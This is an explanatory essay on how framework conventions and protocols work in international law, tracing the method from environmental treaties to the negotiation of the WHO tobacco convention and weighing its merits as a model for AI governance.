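# Framework Conventions and Protocols: How the Tobacco Treaty Was Built and What It Offers AI Governance

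## What a framework convention is and where the method came from

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out aims and general duties, creates standing institutions, and leaves the detailed rules to later treaties, usually called protocols. Governments have used this method since the 1970s, mainly for environmental problems such as marine pollution, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 2003 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, applied it to tobacco, and lawyers have since proposed it for artificial intelligence. A framework convention becomes legally binding on a state through the same steps as any other treaty.

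### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that calling a treaty a convention, covenant, agreement or protocol makes little legal difference. A multilateral treaty has more than two parties.

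The interested states first negotiate a text and then adopt it, which settles the wording. They can adopt it by consensus or, at an international conference, by a vote, which by default requires two thirds of the states present and voting. When the talks take place inside an international organisation, its main representative body usually adopts the text by resolution, as WHO's annual assembly did with the tobacco treaty. Adoption does not commit any state to the substance of the treaty. Only the clauses needed to start the treaty apply at once, such as those on how to join and who keeps the documents, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003).

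The next step is signature, which most multilateral treaties make "subject to ratification". A state that signs on those terms takes on none of the treaty's positive duties, though it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) distinguishes ratification at the international level from the approval that a national constitution may require, often from parliament, which is also called ratification. A state consents to be bound only by the international act, in which it deposits a formal document with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. There is generally no deadline, so a state can remain a signatory indefinitely without ratifying. A state that never signed can usually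 join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

A treaty does not bind even the states that have ratified it until it enters into force. Its text normally sets the condition for this, most often a minimum number of ratifications. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much harder condition: every state listed in one of its annexes must ratify it. Once a treaty is in force, the states that have consented to it are its parties. States that join later become parties on or shortly after the date they deposit their instrument of ratification or accession.

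A state can sometimes join a treaty without accepting all of it by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of particular provisions for that state. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Many environmental treaties prohibit reservations, as does the tobacco treaty.

Amending a treaty is slow, and it can leave the parties under different rules, because an amendment usually binds only those that formally accept it. Under the ozone convention of 1985, for example, an amendment needs a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, then acceptance by at least three quarters of the parties, and even then it applies only to those that accepted it. A 1995 amendment to the Convention on the Rights of the Child enlarged its expert committee from ten members to eighteen. On a literal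 reading, the committee would have had ten members for some countries and eighteen for others. The parties avoided this absurd result by treating the amendment as binding on everyone.

Parties can add technical material to a treaty more quickly through annexes. An annex is part of the treaty, but many treaties limit new annexes to lists, forms and other scientific, procedural or administrative material, so the parties often accept a looser form of consent. Under the 1998 Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals, a new annex takes effect after one year for every party that has not notified the depositary that it cannot accept it. A party that does nothing is therefore bound by the new annex, which would not happen under the usual amendment clause.

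### Three kinds of clause and a two-step process

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of treaty options for AI by Villalobos and Maas, defines framework conventions as "generally multilateral law-making treaties" that set up a two-step process in which the convention leaves obligations underspecified and later protocols add the detail. "Law-making" here means that each party must meet its obligations whether or not the others meet theirs.

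To make the second step possible, a framework convention normally contains at least three kinds of clause. The first sets objectives for the convention and any later agreements that grow out of it. The second makes broad commitments, typically to take "measures" or develop policies towards those objectives, alone or with other states. The third creates institutions, above all a conference of the parties (COP), which is the regular meeting of the treaty's members, and a secretariat to handle administration. The tobacco treaty has all three, as Burci (2020) explains in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Article 3 sets the aim of protecting present and future generations from the consequences of tobacco use. General obligations follow, and articles 23 and 24 establish the COP and the secretariat.

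The second step is the protocol. In treaty practice, some protocols amend an existing treaty, and others add optional rights to a treaty, often on the day it is adopted. A protocol under a framework convention sets specific duties that put the convention's general objectives into effect. It is a treaty in its own right that each state must join separately, so a party to the convention can stay out of every protocol. Most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention. Under the ozone convention, a state that leaves the convention also leaves its protocols.

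Framework conventions are ordinary treaties, not a special legal category. The Vienna Convention has no rules on them because it dates from before the technique was established. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, finds no legal definition or fixed model, only shared characteristics. Villalobos and Maas draw heavily on her work. She also cautions that, because the ordinary law of treaties applies, framework conventions and protocols are "not per se easier to negotiate or more flexible" than other agreements, a point that enthusiasts for the method tend to overlook. For the same reason, the convention is more than a declaration of good intentions. Its broad commitments bind from the day it enters into force, before any protocol exists. A government with a duty to take measures has a wide choice of measures, but it breaches the duty if it takes none.

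Lawyers contrast the method with the piecemeal approach, in which states regulate one part of a larger problem as it stands at the time and set up no process for further agreements. A piecemeal treaty can be more precise from the start. But if the problem changes or a related issue becomes urgent, governments have to organise a new negotiation because there is no COP to take the matter up.

Real treaties often fall between the two models. The 1989 Basel Convention on cross-border shipments of hazardous waste sets detailed duties on transport, which the negotiators had agreed on, but leaves the disputed question of who pays for damage to a later protocol. A treaty like this, which is specific only where negotiators agreed, is a hybrid convention. Villalobos and Maas concede that none of the typical clauses is exclusive to framework conventions, so a framework convention and an ordinary treaty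 with a COP differ partly in degree. One has to check each parent treaty to see how much its negotiators settled.

### Two meanings of the name

The term "framework convention" has a second use that is easily confused with the first. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a framework convention on national minorities in November 1994 and opened it for signature the following February. Here, the word "framework" does not mean that a series of protocols will follow. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities and Explanatory Report* (1995) explains that the situations of minorities differed so much from country to country that the drafters chose mostly "programme-type provisions", which set objectives for the parties to pursue.

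Each state then fills in the detail through its own law and policy, choosing the measures it thinks serve the purpose best and reporting on them to a monitoring system. The convention is still fully binding, as europewatchdog.info's *Protection of National Minorities* stresses. Its duties may become precise in different ways in different countries, whereas under a framework convention in the environmental sense, the parties make vague duties precise by agreeing on a further treaty.

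A treaty's title is therefore a poor guide to what kind of treaty it is. The ozone convention is a standard example of a parent treaty with a protocol, but its name does not include the word "framework". The Council of Europe used the word again in 2024 for its treaty on artificial intelligence. Some treaties fit both meanings. The tobacco treaty does because it provides for protocols and most of its duties concern what governments do at home, such as regulating cigarette packets and banning smoking in public places.

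### From the Mediterranean to tobacco

One of the earliest examples is the Barcelona Convention of 1976, on pollution of the Mediterranean. The coastal states concluded it together with two protocols, one on dumping from ships and aircraft and the other on cooperation in oil spills and similar emergencies. They added a protocol on pollution from land in 1980. The "two-step process" was therefore never a strict sequence, since states can adopt the first protocols together with the convention.

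In *International Environmental Regimes*, Gehring identifies the conference of the parties as the new feature of these treaties. Under older agreements, technical commissions carried out the existing rules, while separate diplomatic conferences dealt with political matters such as revising or extending the treaty. The new conventions gave both functions to one body that met regularly. It supervised how parties applied the rules and could become the permanent place for negotiating new ones.

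The European convention on long-range air pollution, which governments concluded in Geneva in 1979, contained no explicit rule on future protocols or annexes, but its parties went on to adopt protocols anyway. Gehring takes this omission as a sign of how precarious the consensus was. A 1985 protocol required cuts of at least 30 per cent in sulphur emissions or in their flow across borders, and a 1988 protocol dealt with nitrogen oxides. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, under which the convention operates, later listed eight protocols in total (UNECE 2015).

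Much of the groundwork for these protocols was measurement. Fish were dying in Nordic lakes, and nobody could easily trace the damage to nearby sources. Until the link to emissions in Britain, Germany or Poland was proven, the polluting countries could deny that cutting their emissions would help. A joint monitoring programme took emission figures from each government, combined them with models of weather and atmospheric chemistry, and produced annual tables of how much pollution passed from one country to another. The national figures varied greatly in quality, but governments had accepted the method of calculation. By Gehring's account, political negotiations were then free of disputes over how much pollution crossed borders and whether it mattered.

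The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer expressly provided for a conference of the parties that could adopt protocols, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. Two more conventions, on climate change and biological diversity, came in 1992. By the end of the decade, the method had a settled description that people outside environmental law could use. In *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Taylor and Bettcher argued for a tobacco treaty while WHO was preparing the talks. They described a parent treaty that establishes a general consensus about the relevant facts, broad standards and an institutional structure, and protocols that add more specific commitments as scientific understanding or political agreement grows. They cited the treaties on air pollution, ozone and climate as precedents.

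WHO's governing assembly had settled on this model for tobacco in 1996. It adopted the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (the tobacco convention) on 21 May 2003, and the treaty entered into force on 27 February 2005, after the required forty ratifications. By January 2020 it had 181 parties. Burci calls it a "mixed instrument" because most articles contain provisions that a state can carry out immediately, while some, such as the one on the contents of tobacco products, need further elaboration. People close to the process had expected several protocols. *From public health to international law*, an article from 2000, discussed eight possible areas, including taxes, smuggling and duty-free sales. *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*, from the American Society of International Law, named advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability.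 The parties have adopted only one, the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products. It was adopted in 2012 and entered into force in September 2018. In January 2020 it had 58 parties, about a third as many as the convention.

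## Why negotiators agree on general terms first

A framework convention can seem to achieve little for the effort it takes. Governments negotiate a binding treaty for years and take it through their parliaments, but it contains few specific commitments. Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester (2008), in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, support one for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at extremely small scales, but even they call it "an odd instrument" that can have little effect on behaviour in the short term.

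Supporters value a framework mainly because it makes later agreements easier. In 1999 the lawyer Daniel Bodansky wrote a briefing paper on the method for WHO, *The Framework Convention/Protocol Approach*. WHO referred to it in a working paper for the group that prepared the tobacco talks. Abbott and colleagues, who rely on it heavily, take from Bodansky a distinction between "cognitive consensus", agreement about the facts, and "normative consensus", agreement about what governments ought to do. States often have neither when talks begin, and supporters expect the framework to produce both.

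### Uncertain science and disputed costs

A government that does not know how serious a problem is cannot judge whether a specific duty is worth its cost. It might burden its industries for nothing or pay for a remedy that does not work, so it refuses the duty, and if the duty is the whole treaty, it stays out. Under a framework, it only has to support research, share data and report on what it is doing at home. As it learns from that work how large the problem is and which remedies help, it can judge whether a specific duty is worth the cost, and a protocol becomes possible.

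The uncertainty can extend to basic questions. Abbott and colleagues note that governments were once unsure whether human activity was changing the climate at all. With cloning or stem cell research, they may not know whether the activity fits their own values.

The ozone treaties followed roughly this course. Gehring points out that nobody had published observations of damage to the ozone layer until 1985. Until then, governments relied on a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals, and on models of the atmosphere. The committee that assessed the evidence included industry associations as well as governments, because only the producers knew how much they were making. After governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they set up expert panels, including one on how fast the layer was thinning and one on how this would affect people and other living things.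 The panels reported to the group revising the protocol. Taylor and Bettcher put world consumption of CFCs at 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 and 160,000 tonnes in 1996, a fall they credit partly to the treaties.

This could work even if the science was inconclusive. In Gehring's view, whether governments interpret the evidence the same way matters more than how strong it is. A study by one country's scientists, however good, therefore helps the negotiations less than an assessment by a body that all the participants have authorised.

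Disputes over cost are a separate obstacle, because two governments can agree on every fact and still disagree about who should pay. Tobacco was mostly a dispute of this kind. Taylor and Bettcher could already cite four million deaths a year in 2000, so there was little doubt about the harm. Agreeing on tax was much harder. According to *From public health to international law*, the same brand of cigarettes could cost one US dollar in developing countries and five to seven in industrialised ones. A single target rate would have raised prices sharply in some countries and lowered them in others, which made no sense for a health treaty. The European Community, with far fewer members, took until 1992 to agree on minimum tobacco taxes, 35 years after its founding treaty.

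A framework avoids such a dispute by stating that price matters and letting each government set its own tax rate. Article 6 of the tobacco convention says only that a party's measures "may include" tax policies. This wording made the convention easier to agree on but left the dispute unresolved, and more research was never likely to settle it.

Domestic politics, like uncertainty, can lead negotiators to agree on general terms first. A government may fear that voters will resent it for giving up control over a matter they regard as national, or that its opponents will exploit the issue. Abbott and colleagues think such feelings are often a greater barrier than scientific doubt. Small steps give people time to get used to the idea of giving up some control.

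### Splitting the problem into parts

When governments negotiate everything in one text, a dispute over any part can hold up the whole. If they put each subject in a separate agreement, they can conclude the easy ones while still negotiating the rest. According to *From public health to international law*, the method rests on the premise that "smaller, more manageable pieces" advance the overall goal.

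Smuggling shows why some parts of a treaty are easier to agree on than others. In 1997 countries recorded exports of 1,009 billion cigarettes but imports of only 661 billion. After an allowance of 45 billion for duty-free sales, about 303 billion were missing, and the article concludes that smugglers had most of them. Finance ministries lose revenue on smuggled cigarettes whatever their views on smoking. Countries had no such shared interest in tax rates, so a treaty that tied the two subjects together would have been delayed until they agreed on rates.

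Splitting up the subjects can also make agreement harder, however. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, points out that adding or removing issues changes what each government can hope to gain. Suppose one state would lose from strict smuggling controls but gain from a fund to help its tobacco farmers. It might accept the two together but refuse the controls alone, so negotiators who separate the subjects could lose its support for the controls.

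Susskind goes further in *Environmental Diplomacy*. He accepts that splitting a problem sometimes helps, but for the environment he thinks only a comprehensive approach to resources and development can work. He also devotes part of the book to "fundamental flaws" in the convention-protocol method. His objection is most persuasive where one country will make a concession only in exchange for another's. It is weaker for a subject like smuggling, which governments can tackle without first settling other issues.

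A framework convention keeps separate subjects in one forum, so its parties can trade a concession in one protocol for a concession in the next. But since each party chooses which protocols to join, it can accept a concession in one and then decline to join the protocol containing the concession it offered in return. Villalobos and Maas mention the related risk that states will ratify different sets of protocols and the regime will lose its coherence.

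### Wide membership and a permanent meeting

Weak duties make a treaty easy to join, so many governments join, including reluctant ones. They then have to submit reports and send delegations. Their officials hear the evidence, get to know the other delegations and have to explain in public what their governments are doing. Supporters expect some of these governments to accept stronger duties in time. Abbott and colleagues write that the aim is to "enmesh participants in a process of social learning".

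Abbott and colleagues' main example is the 1992 climate convention, which governments negotiated in 18 months and 192 states ratified. Its only emissions target was a non-binding aim for industrialised countries to return to 1990 levels by 2000. But it required every party to publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, and in 1997 its conference of the parties produced the Kyoto Protocol, with mandatory cuts for industrialised countries. Abbott and colleagues concede that the convention "has not been an overwhelming substantive success". It secured near-universal membership and a large body of data, but a change in what reluctant governments were willing to do would be stronger evidence for social learning.

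Standing institutions also make the next negotiation cheaper. A conference needs documents, interpreters, procedures and a host, and Gehring notes that the cost of providing them rises dramatically with the number of states. Without an existing organisation, an interested government has to pay for much of this itself and persuade other states to come.

A government that wants a new treaty also has to find a forum for negotiating it. The Nordic countries spent about a decade looking for one to address acid rain. They began in the 1960s with bilateral talks with the United Kingdom, then tried the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries. They succeeded only when the issue reached a pan-European process that was also dealing with East-West relations. Once a treaty has a conference of the parties (COP), governments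 no longer have to search for a forum for subjects the treaty covers. When governments were preparing what became the Kyoto Protocol, a paper for the climate convention (UNFCCC) cited "institutional economy", since the new agreement could use the convention's secretariat, expert bodies, reporting system and even its COP.

Villalobos and Maas draw on the legal scholar Timothy Meyer's 2014 article *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* for another reason, which has more to do with power than money. Without a standing body, a powerful state can choose different negotiating partners for each issue and leave out any that might be awkward. If it joins a framework convention, it gives up some of that freedom, so other states have a reason to believe that it means to keep negotiating with them. They also have a reason to join early, since membership gives them a right to take part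 in later talks.

The value of this commitment depends on how hard it is for the parties to negotiate elsewhere. A treaty with a Conference of the Parties (COP) does not stop them from making a separate deal among themselves, though they may find it embarrassing.

### The value of waiting

*The Social Control of Technology*, by David Collingridge, describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, because few people depend on it and firms have not yet invested much in one version of it. But nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

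A framework convention lets governments set up the institutions and the duty to monitor the problem while the technology is young, then write the detailed rules when they know more. Economists would say this preserves option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open when better information is on the way. A government that commits to one remedy today loses the chance to pick a better one in five years, and the loss is greatest when the first choice is hard to reverse.

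Treaties are hard to reverse because amending them is slow. Villalobos and Maas warn that a single detailed treaty could lock in the rules for decades, and they see this as a strong argument for a framework convention on AI. Citing Matz-Lück, they add that later protocols can rest on better science, and that a detailed treaty rushed out under pressure may contain unworkable compromises.

Negotiators can also keep their options open without a framework by writing flexible amendment or adjustment procedures into the treaty itself, as Koivurova and Pölönen describe. A detailed treaty with a good procedure can start operating at once and still change later, so the argument from option value is a stronger objection to rigid treaties than to detailed ones.

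Waiting also makes the technology harder to steer, because firms keep investing while governments gather evidence, as Collingridge described. A framework therefore helps with the dilemma only if governments learn enough and write a protocol before the technology is too well established for the protocol to matter. They may have years to do this for a pollutant with a few producers and available substitutes, but perhaps not for a fast-moving product with millions of users.

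### Breadth against depth

Many scholars assume that the more members a treaty has, the less it can require of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom formalized this argument in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). Some invented numbers illustrate the basic logic. Five states would accept duties of at most 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of effort. A common duty for all five cannot exceed 1 unit each, for a total of 5. The three most willing states could agree on 3 units each, for a total of 9. Downs and colleagues concluded that states that want deep cooperation do better to start with a few committed members and admit others later than to invite everyone at the outset.

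In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan showed that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments depends on assuming that all members must set their policies at the same level. If each of the five states can set its own level, the total is 15 units. The state offering 1 unit does not reduce what the state offering 5 contributes, so adding members increases the total effort.

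Framework conventions are closer to Gilligan's case than to the common duty. Each party decides how far to go in meeting the general obligations, and a protocol lets willing states accept stricter rules without expelling the others. But Gilligan's result assumes that the keenest state will still offer 5 units when its neighbours offer less. If its factories can move across the border to escape the rules, it may offer only 2. In such cases, governments want a common duty because it binds their competitors, and the trade-off between wide membership and deep commitments returns.

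Governments can also start small and build up without a framework convention. Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal have compared three routes. A framework convention is binding and has many members, but has little content. A non-binding declaration can have many members and plenty of content. A treaty among a few states can be both binding and detailed. Governments start with whatever they can get and later add what is missing, whether content, binding force or members, so the choice of route depends on which of these is easiest to add.

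### A worked example

The following invented numbers compare a detailed treaty among a few states with a framework among many states, followed by a protocol, over 20 years. A unit is a fixed amount of harm avoided by one state in one year. Benefits under both treaties start in year 3, which leaves 18 years to count.

The detailed treaty binds 40 states, and each delivers 3 units a year, so over 18 years they deliver 40 × 3 × 18 = 2,160 units. The framework binds 160 states, but its duties are so general that each state delivers only 0.25 units a year. Over the same period they deliver 160 × 0.25 × 18 = 720 units, a third as much.

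To catch up, the framework needs a protocol. Suppose that 70 of its 160 parties join one, that it starts to produce benefits *d* years after the framework does, and that it adds 3 units a year for each of them, or 210 a year in all. The total for the framework route is then:

720 + 210 × (18 − *d*)

This exceeds 2,160 only if the protocol is working for more than about 6.9 of the 18 years, so *d* has to be below about 11 years.

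| Delay before the protocol works (*d*) | Framework and protocol | Detailed treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 4,500 | 2,160 |
| 5 years | 3,450 | 2,160 |
| 11 years | 2,190 | 2,160 |
| 12 years | 1,980 | 2,160 |
| 15 years | 1,350 | 2,160 |
| No protocol | 720 | 2,160 |

Actual delays between conventions and protocols have been both shorter and longer than 11 years, so neither route can be assumed better. The result also depends on how many states join the protocol. If only 40 join, the limit on the delay falls from 11 years to 6. With fewer than 27, the framework cannot catch up within the 20 years even if the protocol takes effect immediately.

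The limit rises to about 17 years if the comparison covers 30 years instead of 20, because the protocol has more time to make up for the slow start. If governments expect the protocol after five years but fear that it may never come, the framework is the better choice on average only when the protocol's chance of arriving is above 53 per cent.

The example omits several factors that would change the result, some in favor of the framework and some against it. It assumes that the detailed treaty picked the right remedy, so it does not count option value. If there were an even chance that the remedy was a poor one worth 1 unit instead of 3, the detailed treaty's expected total would drop to 1,440 units, and the framework could still match it after a delay of more than 14 years. The detailed treaty might also take longer to negotiate, in which case its benefits would start after year 3.

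On the other side, the example counts harm avoided in year 20 as equal to harm avoided in year 3. If governments discount later benefits by 5 per cent a year, the limit falls to about 9 years. An early start is worth even more when the damage is irreversible. The example also assumes the detailed treaty stays at 40 members and 3 units, although it could attract new members or tighten its rules. It leaves out companies that move to states outside the treaty. Finally, it attributes everything the members do to the treaty, though some would have acted anyway.

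### Objections and replies

Critics say that the duties in a framework convention are only as strong as the least willing government will accept, and for the convention itself this is largely right. Environmental negotiators mostly work by consensus, which Gehring explains as meaning that no delegation has an objection it treats as an obstacle to the decision. They build a text by removing objections one after another, and an easy way to do that is to make the wording vaguer.

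Supporters reply that the general duties are a minimum, so ambitious governments can do more at home, and that a protocol does not need every state to join. Only 25 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol straight away, but they included most of the major polluters. This answers the objection for willing governments, but unwilling ones can still treat the minimum as a target. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge this, and cite research that attributes the delay in cutting emissions at least partly to the climate convention's lack of concrete obligations. This is difficult to prove, since nobody can observe whether the same governments would have joined a stricter treaty, or what they would have done under it.

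A weak treaty may also relieve the pressure for a strong one. Abbott and colleagues count it as an advantage that a framework lets governments show they take an issue seriously. But a minister can show this at a signing ceremony and then do very little, while the public assumes somebody is dealing with the problem. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov has written about "empty institutions" of this kind in environmental politics.

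Supporters of frameworks usually reply that reports and regular meetings keep attention on the issue, because they give campaigners fresh information and a date on which to use it. But Abbott and colleagues accept that the same process can mobilise groups that oppose regulation, and an industry with a lot to lose will probably be better organised than its critics. Some advocates of the method also argue that governments that go straight to a demanding treaty may sign it without meaning to comply. Whether a framework did any harm depends on the alternative. If there would otherwise have been no treaty, little pressure was lost, but the criticism of frameworks is fair if governments were close to a strong agreement and settled for a framework because it was easier.

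The nanotechnology proposal drew objections about timing. Lynn Bergeson liked its logic but doubted that the necessary parties were ready to make the effort. David Rejeski wondered whether competition between countries left any room for negotiation, or whether only a dramatic event would prompt governments to act. Brent Blackwelder thought the risks too great to wait for a convention and wanted a moratorium first. But an international moratorium is a specific and burdensome duty, and governments that are unsure about the risk have good reason to refuse it. A few governments could still impose a moratorium at home while they negotiated.

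Matz-Lück raises a more basic problem, which Villalobos and Maas accept. Governments that need a framework are probably already deadlocked, and because the framework only postpones their disagreement, the talks on a specific and enforceable protocol will be long and difficult too.

This also makes it hard to judge how well framework conventions work. If governments choose the method for their most difficult problems, their protocols will be slow even if the method helps, and a comparison with ordinary treaties on easier subjects will make it look worse than it is. The cause of the deadlock is a better guide to whether the method helps. Governments that disagreed about the ozone layer because they were unsure of the science could learn from joint research. Those that disagreed about cigarette taxes already knew what they stood to lose, so a protocol had to offer them money, exemptions or a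 longer transition.

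## How the tobacco convention was negotiated and what it fixed at once

The tobacco talks lasted from October 1999 to early March 2003. Governments argued mainly about money, trade and how far the treaty should reach into national law. The convention they produced set firm deadlines on some subjects and imposed almost no duties on others.

### Early advocates and an unused power

WHO began working on tobacco in 1970 and spent more than twenty years studying the health effects of smoking and advising governments, especially in developing countries, on national programmes. It published surveys of tobacco legislation by Ruth Roemer, an American health lawyer, in 1982, 1987 and 1993. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the lawyer Allyn Taylor analysed the need to move from national to international legal strategies in a 1996 article in the *Yale Journal of International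 Law*. Judith Mackay, a physician based in Hong Kong, was another early advocate, and Derek Yach directed WHO's tobacco work when the talks began.

By then, smoking was declining in the rich countries that had introduced controls since the 1960s, but a few multinational companies had come to dominate the industry. Freer trade and foreign investment helped them expand in developing countries and Eastern Europe. Burci explains that national measures needed international backing, partly because trade law was limiting what governments could do to protect health.

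In 1995 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, asked for a report on whether guidelines, a declaration or a convention would be feasible. A year later it chose a framework convention, based on a study by legal experts. Burci describes the choice as a compromise. Its supporters wanted a binding treaty but saw that states with large tobacco interests would not accept strict duties immediately.

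Article 19 of WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt treaties on any matter within the organisation's competence, by a two-thirds vote. The Assembly had never used this power before the tobacco convention, so WHO's staff had no experience of running treaty talks. Most of the national delegates came from health ministries and had none either. The Assembly did not use the power again until the pandemic agreement of May 2025.

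Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway who became WHO's director-general in 1998, made tobacco control one of her main projects. In February 2003, near the end of the talks, she said that tobacco had killed 4.9 million people the previous year.

### What the World Bank report changed

The World Bank published *Curbing the Epidemic* in 1999. The report confirmed that tobacco use had high social and economic costs, and it identified cost-effective measures that would reduce smoking while increasing government revenue.

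To see how both can happen, suppose a country sells 100 million packets a year at two dollars each, including one dollar of tax, so it collects 100 million dollars. If it raises the tax by 20 cents and smokers buy 5 per cent fewer packets, it sells 95 million and collects 114 million dollars. It would lose revenue only if sales fell by more than a sixth, which is unlikely after a 10 per cent price rise on an addictive product.

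Burci considers the report a significant development that validated WHO's approach. The source of the argument probably mattered as much as its content, because a finance minister could dismiss a health agency's views on tax revenue more easily than the World Bank's. WHO's own draft texts for the convention cited the Bank even for death figures, using its forecast that tobacco, then responsible for one in ten adult deaths, would cause one in six by 2030, or ten million a year.

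The report weakened the objection that tobacco control would cost governments money, but governments were still unwilling to let a treaty set their taxes, and the report did little to reassure tobacco-growing countries.

### The working group and the six sessions

In May 1999 the Assembly set up a body to negotiate the convention and a working group to prepare for the negotiations. According to Burci, several governments were reluctant to begin negotiating an unprecedented treaty based only on WHO's studies. The working group let them discuss the treaty's possible contents without bargaining over them, and learn how treaties are made.

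Any WHO member could take part in the working group. Its April 2000 report records 114 member states at the first meeting, in October 1999, and 142 at the second, in March 2000. WHO held three technical conferences between the meetings. The one in New Delhi gave more than 50 developing countries a chance to discuss the treaty from their own point of view.

A WHO paper of July 2000, held among the papers of the Hong Kong Legislative Council, records the group's comments. Most delegations wanted a strong but general convention that as many states as possible could join. Some warned that too many specific duties would keep countries out, while others wanted a tough treaty that set standards. Some delegations wanted to concentrate on cross-border problems, such as smuggling and foreign advertising, and others wanted to cover domestic policy as well. The group saw enough consensus on protecting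 young people, preventing smuggling and labelling tobacco products properly.

The drafts offered alternative wordings, including four for the convention's objective. The first aimed to protect present and future generations by reducing tobacco use, and the fourth aimed to provide a framework for tobacco control that would end tobacco use altogether. The final Article 3 combines the protection of present and future generations with a framework, but it aims to reduce tobacco use "continually and substantially" rather than end it.

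The preparatory phase also encouraged a mistaken belief that governments could negotiate several protocols alongside the convention. The Assembly told the negotiating body to concentrate on the convention.

That body held six sessions, starting in October 2000, and about 170 states and the European Union attended at least one. During the first four sessions, the delegations kept adding proposals to a "rolling text" and agreed on almost none of it. Burci blames this partly on health officials who were new to treaty talks and refused to weaken provisions they considered essential. Other delegations responded with weak counterproposals, and the talks stalled. Regional groups, especially the African group and the European Union, also made it harder to trade concessions because each came with a strong common position.

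The chairman rescued the talks by writing a complete text, dated June 2002. At the fifth session it replaced the rolling text and became the only basis for discussion. Delegations that had been adding alternatives now had to say what they could not accept in a finished draft. In the last two sessions the health officials made painful concessions to several key states, and the negotiators finished in early March 2003. The Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 21 May, without needing the two-thirds vote.

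### Advertising and national constitutions

Public health officials wanted a total ban on tobacco advertising. Some governments, notably the United States, replied that they could not legally impose one because their constitutions gave some protection to "commercial speech", which includes advertising. When the European Community joined the treaty, it declared that some of its member states might have the same difficulty.

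In Article 13, the negotiators kept the requirement that each party comprehensively ban tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, but made an exception for parties whose constitutions do not allow this. Those parties must instead restrict all three and meet minimum requirements, such as prohibiting misleading advertising and requiring health warnings on any advertisements they still permit.

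The final article on advertising is stronger than the early drafts, although Burci treats the loss of the total ban as a defeat for the health officials. In a 2005 letter to Hong Kong legislators, the cigarette company JT International described the two options from July 2000. One would have prohibited advertising aimed at children and adolescents and let governments choose whether to regulate or prohibit other advertising. The other required only appropriate restrictions. The company also told the legislators that a "comprehensive ban" was less restrictive than a prohibition. The treaty gives this reading little support, since it excuses a party from the comprehensive ban only if there is a constitutional obstacle.

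### Trade and health

Many countries wanted Article 2 to say that protecting health takes priority over economic interests. Others worried that governments would use health rules to keep out foreign products. The working group's draft included a principle, also found in environmental treaties, that trade measures for tobacco control must not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as a disguised restriction on trade. Some delegations wanted to delete or change this principle because WHO dealt with health, not trade.

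Neither side got the wording it wanted, and the convention leaves open whether health measures or trade law would prevail in a conflict. The preamble gives priority to the parties' "right to protect public health", and Article 2 encourages them to go further than the convention requires. But any stricter rules must be "in accordance with international law", which includes trade law.

Courts and tribunals faced the question later. Philip Morris lost an investment claim against Uruguay in 2016, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled for Australia in 2018 after several countries challenged its plain packaging law. Burci reports that governments won virtually all such cases, and that the convention helped them because judges and arbitrators took it as evidence of a global consensus that the measures were legitimate. A clause on the priority of health would have been clearer, but the treaty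 was useful without one because it was widely accepted.

### Liability

Lawsuits in the United States had made tobacco companies pay for the harm their products caused, and some delegations hoped to do the same internationally. An early draft stated that the industry should be "held accountable for past, present and future public health harm" worldwide. Several delegations supported this wording, but others thought it too direct for that stage or wanted to leave liability to national law.

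A worldwide liability system posed considerable legal difficulties, so the treaty left liability to national law. Article 19 only requires a party to "consider" legislation on liability or promote its existing laws. Parties also exchange information on court cases and help each other in legal proceedings, but only where they agree to. The subject was still open in November 2025, when the COP invited governments to consider strengthening their use of the article, according to *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment and liability* from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

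### Money for poorer states

Developing countries that grew tobacco wanted guaranteed financial support before they would take part, but richer countries did not want to commit to what could amount to farm subsidies. During the preparatory talks, some delegations asked for clear funding arrangements before the treaty was adopted. One proposal would have exempted tobacco-dependent countries until UN agencies and the World Bank helped them find alternatives.

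The negotiators had agreed early on to focus on the demand for tobacco, as a concession to tobacco-growing countries. The convention does not limit how much tobacco a country may grow. When Brazil, a large producer, ratified it, the country declared that the convention did not prohibit tobacco production or restrict national support for growers.

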